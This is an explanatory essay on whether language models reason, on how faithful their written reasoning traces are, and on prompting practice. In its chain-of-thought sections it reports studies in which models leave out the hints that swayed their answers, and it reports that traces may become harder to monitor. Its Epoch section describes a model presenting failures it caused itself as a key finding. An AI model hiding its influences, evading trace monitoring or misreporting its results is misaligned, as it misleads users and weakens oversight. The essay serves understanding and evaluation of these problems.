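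The Hanoi failures seem to arise in carrying out the procedure, but they don't fit a constant error rate. A model that got one move in 40 wrong at every puzzle size would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that tiny inaccuracies in the attention mechanism build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. It reports a test with ten disks whose labels were in random order, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. As the number of requested moves rose, accuracy fell along the curve the theory predicts. This fit doesn't prove the theory, but it shows that accuracy can collapse without a sudden failure of reasoning.

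Newer models can handle harder versions of a task before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on nine tasks, each at increasing levels of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually collapsed between the first and third levels on tasks with many constraints or steps, whereas GPT-5 Pro solved most tasks up to the fifth or sixth level. Models got furthest on Tower of Hanoi, which has a repetitive solution, and failed sooner on Rubik's Cube and on logic problems with many simultaneous constraints.

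#### Whether current models still have the fault

In 2026 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" because they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Bubeck has inside knowledge of OpenAI's training, but he also has a stake in the answer, and he didn't describe the quirk.

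He may be right about the original puzzles, but the broader claim that accuracy no longer falls as problems get longer is false for GPT-5.5. *MechReasoner* (2026) tested it and eight other models on 1,120 questions about how physical mechanisms behave. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 60.9%, but its accuracy was 19.6 to 75 percentage points lower on the most complex questions than on the simplest, depending on the type of question. Part of the fall comes from strict marking. On one type of question, GPT-5.5 judged 98.4% of the individual cases correctly, but only 79.7% of its complete answers were free of errors.

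*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on circuit problems that need more steps as they get deeper. The models scored 1% on the deep problems without tools, but solved at least 88% of them when they could write and run code.

Apple's researchers were therefore right that models make errors when they carry out a long procedure token by token, and that more room to write doesn't solve this. Their claim that this is a limit on reasoning in general is weaker. Few people could work out 255 Tower of Hanoi moves in their heads without a mistake, but we don't conclude that they can't reason. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published similar results, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls it. That framing is more useful to engineers, and the experiment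 with code suggests how to get that reliability.

### Right answers from shortcuts

A test that only counts right answers may not show how a model found them. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier collection of 480 tasks built around simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people had scored 91% on it and GPT-4 25%.

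By 2025, reasoning models had caught up with people on text versions of these puzzles. To test whether the models had found the intended rules, Mitchell and other researchers asked them to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). One puzzle, for example, requires removing the top and bottom objects, a rule that applies to objects of any size, colour or number. The models' rules often relied on accidental features of the examples, and captured the intended idea far less often than people's rules did. When the puzzles came as images, models gave many more wrong answers, but sometimes stated the right rule and then applied it badly. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the text puzzles and may have understated their grasp of the image puzzles.

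A model's stated rule isn't necessarily the rule it used, so it is less direct evidence than an experiment on the model's activations. The stated rule can still be a reason for caution about new cases, because a rule based on an accidental feature will stop working when that feature changes.

Video games with unexplained rules exposed a similar weakness in early 2026. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a small game whose goal it has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 thought of more possibilities, including the right one, but often failed to commit to it. Models also mistook new games for famous ones, which is a clear example of matching by surface similarity. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 took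 a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks.

That changed later in 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. An engineer who had concluded in the spring that language models couldn't learn unfamiliar games would have been wrong within the year. The score doesn't establish whether Astra's understanding of each game would carry over to a variant, the question the Santa Fe study examined for grids.

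### Problems with no published solution

Researchers can't be sure that an altered question differs enough from everything in a model's training data. An open problem in mathematics avoids this difficulty, because nobody has written a solution for the model to retrieve.

The International Mathematical Olympiad comes close to a test on new problems. Its organisers choose six new problems each year, and in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of them, enough for a gold medal. Because the problems were new, the models could not have retrieved finished solutions. They may still have relied heavily on familiar methods, since Olympiad problems draw on a limited range of techniques, and decades of past problems, which human contestants also practise on, are available with full solutions.

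In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, an open problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the model was general-purpose and succeeded in one attempt. Mathematicians had worked on the question for 80 years, so the model had no well-known recipe to apply with different numbers.

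The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 excludes even more. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that the time taken by any method must grow exponentially, at least as fast as c^n for some fixed c greater than 1. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reporting that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

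Much of the literature on algorithms had assumed that the hypothesis was true, so a system that produced the most likely continuation of a text on the subject would have said, wrongly, that no such algorithm exists. The result therefore excludes imitation of expert opinion as well as retrieval of a stored solution. Finding an algorithm is also evidently a different ability from executing one, since models in the puzzle experiments had done badly at solving individual logic problems of this kind by hand, yet within months a model devised a faster method for solving all of them.

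The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI in November 2026, settled a question Bernhard Riemann raised in 1859. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. More than 160 years of published attempts contained no correct proof to copy. The proof is less direct evidence of what a model can do alone than Anthropic's algorithm is, because people may have contributed some of the decisive steps.

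Companies publish their successes, so these cases don't show how reliably models solve open problems. But one success is enough to refute the claim that a language model can only return what somebody has already written.

### Approximate retrieval and checking

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts these results but doubts that they require reasoning. His working hypothesis, he told Quanta Magazine, is that models perform "approximate retrieval". They produce steps that resemble the steps in their training data and join them into a plausible solution, rather than looking up a whole answer. Something else can then check the solution. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

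During post-training, automatic checks reward the kinds of steps that lead to working code or correct proofs, which would explain why models have improved so much in programming and mathematics. Ordinary software can also reject bad output when a product is in use. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Bubeck says that the unit distance solution came from the model's own reasoning, without Lean, and that the model reasons "like a human would". If so, a verifier at the time of use can't explain that result, though checks during training still might. Kambhampati also explains the Apple results by saying that training covers procedures only up to a certain length, and that newer models have extended that length.

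It is unclear how broadly to define "approximate retrieval". Human mathematicians also recall techniques and combine them, and referees check the result. If approximate retrieval includes combining many known steps in an untried order to reach a conclusion that contradicts the literature, it differs from reasoning mainly in name. The hypothesis is useful to an engineer only if it predicts failures that a reasoner wouldn't have.

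It does make two such predictions. The first is that accuracy will fall as a task moves away from the training examples, even if the task gets no harder. GPT-4's trouble with the 12-place cipher supports this, as do the games that GPT-5.5 mistook for Breakout, but the crossing with 100 pairs and the 3-SAT algorithm count against it. The second is that models will do worse where nobody can check the output automatically, as in most office work, because neither training nor use then supplies a clear signal.

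### Work without an automatic check

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. In the first round, in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against Epoch's standards for its employees, where 100% means Epoch could safely hand over the task.

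*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with averages of 65%. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's charts and still produced a cluttered one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Lawsen had accused Apple's researchers of the same mistake, so it isn't unique to models, but an Epoch employee would have been expected to catch it.

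In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

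Approximate retrieval without a good check would produce these weaknesses. But some failures may come from missing context, as the colleague picture predicts, since a new employee wouldn't know Epoch's house style or unwritten expectations either. The scores also understate what models can do at Epoch, because Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to pass it most of the time. A handful of tasks at one research group can't represent office work in general.

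The Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, gives a broader sample and a similar result. It measures how often human judges rate an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in 2026. That is still low, but a sixfold rise is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on work that has no automatic check.

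Neither the view that models match patterns nor the view that they reason predicts all these results. The table shows which view predicts the results better for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Strongest recent evidence | Which description predicts it better |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions with altered details | The five best models answered 96% to 98% of *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on one try | Reasoner, though some errors are answers to the familiar version |
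| Rare variants of common procedures | o1 improved greatly on GPT-4 but still did better when the answer was likely text | Pattern matcher for GPT-4, a mixture for o1 |
| Long procedures without tools | Two frontier models scored 1% on deep circuit problems in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* | Neither; a component whose error rate rises with length fits better |
| Long procedures with code | The same two models solved at least 88% | Reasoner |
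| Abstract puzzles in text | Models matched people's accuracy in 2025 but often stated accidental rules | Pattern matcher |
| Unfamiliar games | GPT-5.5 mistook new games for old ones; GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% | Pattern matcher for GPT-5.5, reasoner for GPT-6 Astra |
| Open problems in mathematics | AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which much of the literature had assumed | Reasoner |
| Open-ended professional work | None of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task, as Hong found | Approximate retrieval, or a colleague who lacks context |

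## What written reasoning steps reveal about how an answer was reached

Many products label a model's reasoning trace "thinking", which combines three separate claims: that writing out steps improves answers, that the steps cause the answer, and that they accurately describe how the model reached it. The evidence that writing out steps improves answers is overwhelming. The steps often cause the answer too, though many have almost no effect on it. The claim that they are accurate has the weakest support, and anyone who uses a trace as an explanation relies on it.

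### Why writing steps helps

In 2022, researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning, or just an instruction to think step by step. Quanta Magazine describes this technique, chain-of-thought prompting, as "half-discovered, half-devised". Reasoning models, starting with o1 in 2024, write such steps unprompted, so it is unclear whether the instruction is still worth including.

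Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) use DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to explain the training in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* Developers collect problems with checkable answers, and the model writes several traces and answers for each. Software checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the sequences that ended in correct answers more likely. The content of the trace typically doesn't affect the reward, so a trace full of errors gets the same reward as a sound one if the answer is right. This training therefore favors tokens that help the model reach correct answers, whether or not those tokens are truthful.

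Written steps help partly because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before producing each token. One example is tracking a ball under one of five cups through 200 swaps, where the effect of each swap depends on all the earlier ones. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) says that, in theory, a standard network can't solve sufficiently long problems of this kind in a single pass, though the proof rests on a widely accepted conjecture. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, each pass has to handle only one swap.

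### Dots in place of words

Pfau and colleagues also tested whether extra tokens help when they carry no information. They trained a small model on lists of numbers such as 01, 10, 73 and 27. The task was to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. The numbers 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. Models that answered immediately failed on long lists, even with five times as many training steps. A model that produced a row of dots before its answer got 100% right.

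The dots help because the network can compare a different pair of numbers at each dot, all in parallel, and gather the results at the end. Dots wouldn't help much with the cups, because a dot doesn't record where the ball is, so later passes have no new result to build on.

The small model learned to use dots only after training on worked examples whose steps could run in parallel, and commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from them. Some larger models now benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 filler tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on questions that require adding two facts. Dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on two-step questions about letters. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which suggests that the models were using the filler to work on the question. These gains are modest, but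 they show that a model can do useful work that readers can't see in its written output.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a correct path and a trace from A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace listed the squares that A* considered, with their distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every line of a model's trace. The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and paths but paired each maze with the trace from a different maze, which kept the form of the traces but removed their connection to the problem.

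| Training data | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | No trace |
| Paths and correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths and swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |

The swapped traces helped as much as the correct ones, even though they described the wrong maze. Further training that rewarded only correct paths didn't reliably make traces more valid. On a second type of maze, a model trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy after this further training, while its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

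This shows that a trace can improve answers without accurately describing how the model reached them, but not that models ignore what they write. The swapped traces contained nothing about the maze being solved, so those models had to learn to do without their content. A model trained on relevant steps might well learn to use them. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3 8B, but testing whether an existing model uses its steps requires altering those steps.

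### Steps with little effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this for individual steps in mathematical reasoning. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and measured how much the probability of its original answer moved. They ran the test once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the answer needed this step, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, to see whether this step could produce the answer without their support. The score averages the two effects:

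score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first test and from 0.40 to 0.30 in the second. The step's score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.10), or 0.06. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

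Some decorative steps looked like careful checking. In one example, the trace contained a correct check, but the model still gave the wrong answer when the researchers altered the numbers before it. An engineer who sees "let me verify this" in a trace therefore can't assume the check would have caught a mistake.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) instead cut traces off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. The model typically went from no settled answer to its final one in a single sentence, and the rest of the trace changed almost nothing. A Gemma 4 model often reached this point after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers before that point, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. They had left out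 traces that didn't improve the answer, so the share of text that doesn't affect the answer may be higher in ordinary use.

Zhao and colleagues found that later steps in a trace mattered more on average, so engineers can't simply trust the first half. The two groups used different methods and mostly different models, and I know of no rule for identifying the steps that mattered.

The difficulty of the question may be a better guide. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often identify DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start of the trace, long before a second model could identify it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved at about the same rate, which suggests that the text reflected real progress.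 The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, and Scalena and colleagues found that model family matters more than difficulty.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

A step can also cause an answer without meaning what it seems to mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and that people shouldn't assume the tokens' English meaning is what carries it. Similarly, someone who writes "Anna" on a shopping list may mean the candles for Anna's cake. The word leads them to buy candles, but other readers couldn't tell that from the word alone.

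Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its false account of carrying the one after it had answered. A reasoning trace is written before the answer, so it could be more truthful, and researchers have tested this by planting hints. In a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, some feature of the prompt changed the models' answers but never appeared in their written reasoning. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the answer changes while the reasoning stays roughly constant, so the written reasoning can't be the whole cause of the answer.

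In 2025, Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models by asking them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

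In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%). These rates depend on how responses are classified, and three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same responses. Someone who reads only the final answers will also miss most acknowledgments, since a keyword search found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers.

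Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems without them. Models sometimes gave the same yes-or-no answer to logically contradictory questions and justified it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models also did this, but less often.

A model asked afterwards how it reached an answer may leave out reasoning that influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into reasoning traces reliably changed the answers. When asked to explain a changed answer, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted reasoning 35.3% of the time if it was plausible and 5.1% if it was extreme.

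### When a task requires written steps

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that the hint tests were too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR's researchers instead chose mathematics problems that a model failed in all ten attempts, and supplied clues that took work to decipher. One clue was a fake software record that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

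Among 21,272 responses where the model couldn't have used the clue without written steps, METR found only three in which it plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This is strong evidence that hard reasoning leaves signs in the trace. However, METR counted a trace as faithful if it showed the main steps, even if the model lied about where they came from, for example by saying it saw the calculation in a dream. Models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of admitting they used the clue, even when the clue was complex. METR also used an unusual prompt to make models use the clues.

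This result fits the cups and dots examples. When a task needs many operations in sequence, the intermediate results have to appear in the trace in some form. For other tasks, the trace may contain almost anything. Prejudice against a loan applicant can influence a decision without any calculation, so the trace can omit it.

This protection may weaken as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some architecture changes let models solve more without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase models' control over what their traces contain. OpenAI expects traces to become harder to monitor as a result. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent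 depth", which does some of the reasoning outside the written sequence.

### The argument over calling it thinking

Kambhampati and colleagues presented their position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They don't deny that traces improve answers, or that some contain sound reasoning. Their claim is that traces needn't have any meaning for a human reader, and that calling them thoughts creates false confidence and leads researchers astray. They suggest treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write because it raises the chance of a correct answer:

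P(correct | prompt + trace) > P(correct | prompt)

This inequality can hold even if the trace makes no sense. Kambhampati and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as support. An early version mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it to write readable ones.

They go too far in dismissing the "aha" moments that DeepSeek celebrated. They argue that a model has no internal state that "aha" could reflect, so the word changes nothing except the context. But Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed large shifts in the expected answer. Boppana's team couldn't consistently match these phrases to shifts at the same moment, so an "aha" is some evidence that the model's answer was unsettled, but it doesn't reliably show when the answer changed.

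Bubeck of OpenAI, who holds that models do reason in their traces, told Quanta Magazine that anyone could check this for the unit distance problem because OpenAI had released the chain of thought. OpenAI had actually released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Bubeck is probably right that the model relied on its trace, since it is hard to see how it could find a new proof of that kind without writing down intermediate results. But a rewritten summary can't show whether the original trace accurately described how the model found the proof.

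### Logging, displaying and explaining

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw traces from their reasoning models, so a customer who logs "the reasoning" may be storing a summary. Logging it is still usually worthwhile. A trace that mentions the wrong refund policy gives an engineer something to check, which is useful even if the policy turns out not to be the cause. The absence of a suspicious reason is much weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer. To rerun a case, engineers also need the log to include the full input, the model version and any tool calls. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their criticism because a request to a database has a definite meaning outside the model.

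Automatic monitoring of logs can work, but it produces many false alarms when the problem is rare. METR's detector caught 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. If one response in 1,000 involved the behaviour of interest, a detector this accurate would almost always catch it, but it would also flag about 38 of the other 999, and someone would need time to read the flagged responses.

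Showing traces to users is harder to justify, partly because a plausible trace may make a wrong answer more persuasive. Evidence for the answer, such as the relevant policy clause or a test result, is more useful to a user who needs to check it.

The riskiest way to use a model's chain of thought is as an explanation of its answer, and this use is common. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, the figure was 16 of 42. An engineer should accept a chain of thought as an explanation only after tests show that the answer depends on the reasons given.

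### Testing the reason for a refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a model to assess loan applications, and its policy is to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. An applicant earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,290 of it towards debts, or 43%. The model refuses the loan. In its written reasoning, it calculates the ratio correctly, compares it with the limit and concludes that the application fails. Most loan officers would find this reasoning convincing.

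*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a suitable test. The engineer changes the factor that the trace presents as decisive, reruns the model, and checks whether both decisions fit the rule implied by the trace. Here the engineer lowers the debt payments to $900, or 30% of income, and leaves everything else alone. The trace implies that the model should now approve the loan. Because sampling varies, the engineer runs each version 20 times, and also tries changing a detail that the trace never mentions. The results might look like this:

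| Application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original, with debt payments at 43% of income | 20 |
| Debt payments lowered to 30% | 18 |
| Original debt payments, different postcode | 5 |

Lowering the debt payments hardly changed the decision, so the refusal didn't depend on the reason in the trace. The trace could still be incomplete rather than false, if the applicant also fails another rule, such as a minimum time in their job. The postcode result is more serious. With a different postcode, the model usually approved an applicant who was over the limit, so it wasn't applying the policy consistently, and its decision depended on the postcode, which the trace didn't mention. Since postcodes can be a proxy for ethnicity, the lender may be discriminating without knowing it.

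Deleting the debt ratio from the trace, instead of changing the application, would show only whether the written ratio affects the decision. Even if it does, the model might have emphasized the ratio because of the postcode. The ratio would then be a real cause of the refusal but a misleading explanation of it.

If lowering the debt payments had turned 20 refusals into 20 approvals, the engineer could reasonably tell this applicant that debt was the reason. The postcode might still affect decisions on other applicants, particularly those near the limit, so the lender should repeat the test on a sample of past applications. It can't test every detail a model might respond to, so it should start with those that the law or its own policy forbids it to use.

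For a rule this simple, the lender could avoid the problem by having ordinary code calculate the ratio and apply the limit. Young cites Faithful CoT, a method that extends this approach: a model translates a question into a program, which then computes the answer. The program shows how the answer was calculated, though the model may still mistranslate the question. Nobody can write such a program for judgments like whether a business plan is credible, so for those the lender has to keep changing the inputs and comparing the decisions.

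## How the picture of the model shapes prompts

How engineers picture a language model affects how they prompt it. Someone who thinks of it as a text predictor gives it text to continue, while someone who thinks of it as a colleague explains the job. Each picture has also led to habits, such as telling the model that it is an expert or warning it that mistakes have consequences. In experiments, these habits mostly have small or inconsistent effects, and model developers have withdrawn some of their earlier prompting advice.

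### One task in four styles

Suppose the shop needs a prompt that decides whether an email asks for a refund. An engineer with the pattern-matcher picture writes the beginning of a document whose most likely continuation is the answer:

> Email: My toaster never arrived and I'd like my money back.
> Refund requested: yes
>
> Email: The toaster came today. How do I clean the crumb tray?
> Refund requested: no
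>
> Email: The kettle came with a cracked lid, same as the last one. I don't want a third. Can you sort this out?
> Refund requested:

This prompt shows the task through worked examples, which engineers call few-shot examples, and contains no instructions. The unfinished last line makes "yes" or "no" a likely next token. Base models need a prompt like this because they only continue text.

An engineer with the function picture writes a specification with an output schema, meaning a fixed form for the answer that ordinary code can check:

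> Classify the email below. Return only a JSON object with one field, "refund_requested", whose value is "yes", "no" or "unclear". Use "yes" if the customer asks for money back, or rejects both the product and a replacement. Use "no" if the customer asks only for something else. Use "unclear" in all other cases.

The colleague picture leads to a briefing:

> We sell kitchen appliances online. Customers wait days for refunds because staff have to read every email first, so we want likely refund requests to go straight to the refunds team. Many customers never use the word "refund". If we miss a request, we may lose the customer, whereas a false alarm takes a minute of a colleague's time. Does the email below ask for a refund? If you can't tell, say so.

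The role-player picture leads to a persona:

> You are an experienced customer-service clerk. You read every email impartially and record what the customer wants, even if the shop would prefer something else. Does the customer who wrote the email below want a refund?

These prompts differ in content as well as style. The specification has a rule that covers the kettle email, and the briefing explains which mistakes are serious, but the persona prompt has neither. If the briefing did better than the persona prompt in a test, the engineer couldn't tell whether treating the model as a colleague had helped or only the extra information had. A fair comparison of styles would put the same information in every prompt.

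Most prompts in real software mix the styles. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis which found that such prompts commonly start with a role, followed by instructions, context, the output format and examples.

### Whether the labels on examples must be correct

In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues reported a result that seemed to support the pattern-matcher picture. When they replaced the labels on the examples in prompts with random ones, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples apparently helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the layout. If so, the models weren't learning the task from the examples, because random labels don't show which answers are correct.

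Later experiments limited this conclusion. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, by Yoo and colleagues, found the same year that the importance of correct labels varied with the set-up, including the size of the model and the wording around the examples. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, so that positive texts were labelled "negative" and vice versa. Small models largely ignored the swap, but large ones tended to follow it and give the "wrong" answers. All these models are old, but the trend with size suggests that a wrong label in a prompt does more damage in a capable model than in a weak one, which is a reason for engineers to check the labels.

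Advice on examples has also become more cautious. In 2024, Google recommended always including them. A 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* still recommends them but advises always pairing them with clear instructions, because models may otherwise pick up unintended patterns. For instance, if every refund request in the shop's examples mentions a broken product, the model may treat complaints about breakage as refund requests.

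Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of output. But *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic's guidance on coding agents, reports that examples of how to use a tool confine the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. Both can be right, because a narrow range suits a classifier, which should give the same kind of answer every time, while an agent looking for the cause of a bug may need an approach that nobody put in the prompt.

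### Expert personas

If a model is a role-player, it should give better answers when it plays an expert than when it plays nobody in particular. This could work if the network has the relevant knowledge but would normally answer like a casual writer. The role can't supply knowledge that the network lacks.

In studies of accuracy, personas have not reliably helped. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that persona labels had small and hard-to-predict effects on multiple-choice questions. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models, some of them trained to imitate reasoning models. Every version of the expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and the shortest version lowered it the least.

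The same study found mixed results on MT-Bench, where a model grades open-ended answers out of 10. Long personas raised scores in five of the eight categories, including information extraction (by 0.65) and science (by 0.60), but lowered the coding score by 0.65. The paper's explanation is that personas help with skills that come from post-training, such as following a format, and interfere with knowledge from pretraining. That may be true, but MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so the result for any one category could easily be due to chance.

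A larger study, *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 open-ended questions, using 38 expert roles in six domains. The average differences were small, but personas changed the character of the responses considerably and did best in advisory settings such as medicine and psychology. Models also graded these answers, and the paper warns that such graders may favour long answers and professional vocabulary. Part of the measured benefit may therefore be that the answers sounded more expert. That would be a drawback in a medical product, because patients may trust a wrong answer more if it sounds like a doctor's. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* accordingly treats unsupported real-world details as a flaw and measures them alongside any gain in depth.

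Anthropic and OpenAI still recommend giving the model a role. Anthropic advises developers to set one to focus the model's behaviour and tone, and says that even one sentence makes a difference. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* includes a sample prompt that describes the model as a "world class web developer". The Decoder noted in 2026 that role definitions, which some had dismissed as outdated, were back at the top of OpenAI's suggested prompt structure. The structure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes one or two sentences on the model's function, context and job. This is closer to a job description than to a claim of expertise, and it gives the model information it can use. The shop could reasonably use a persona to set the tone of its customer replies, but should test one before relying on it to classify emails.

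### Orders, threats and "think step by step"

Engineers who take the colleague picture literally may try to motivate the model. LivePerson, which sells customer-service chatbots, tells its customers that emotional language can improve performance and suggests phrases such as "You will be penalized" and "I believe in your abilities!" An engineer who sees the model as a pattern matcher could give the same advice for a different reason. People may write more carefully after an urgent request, and the training text would reflect this.

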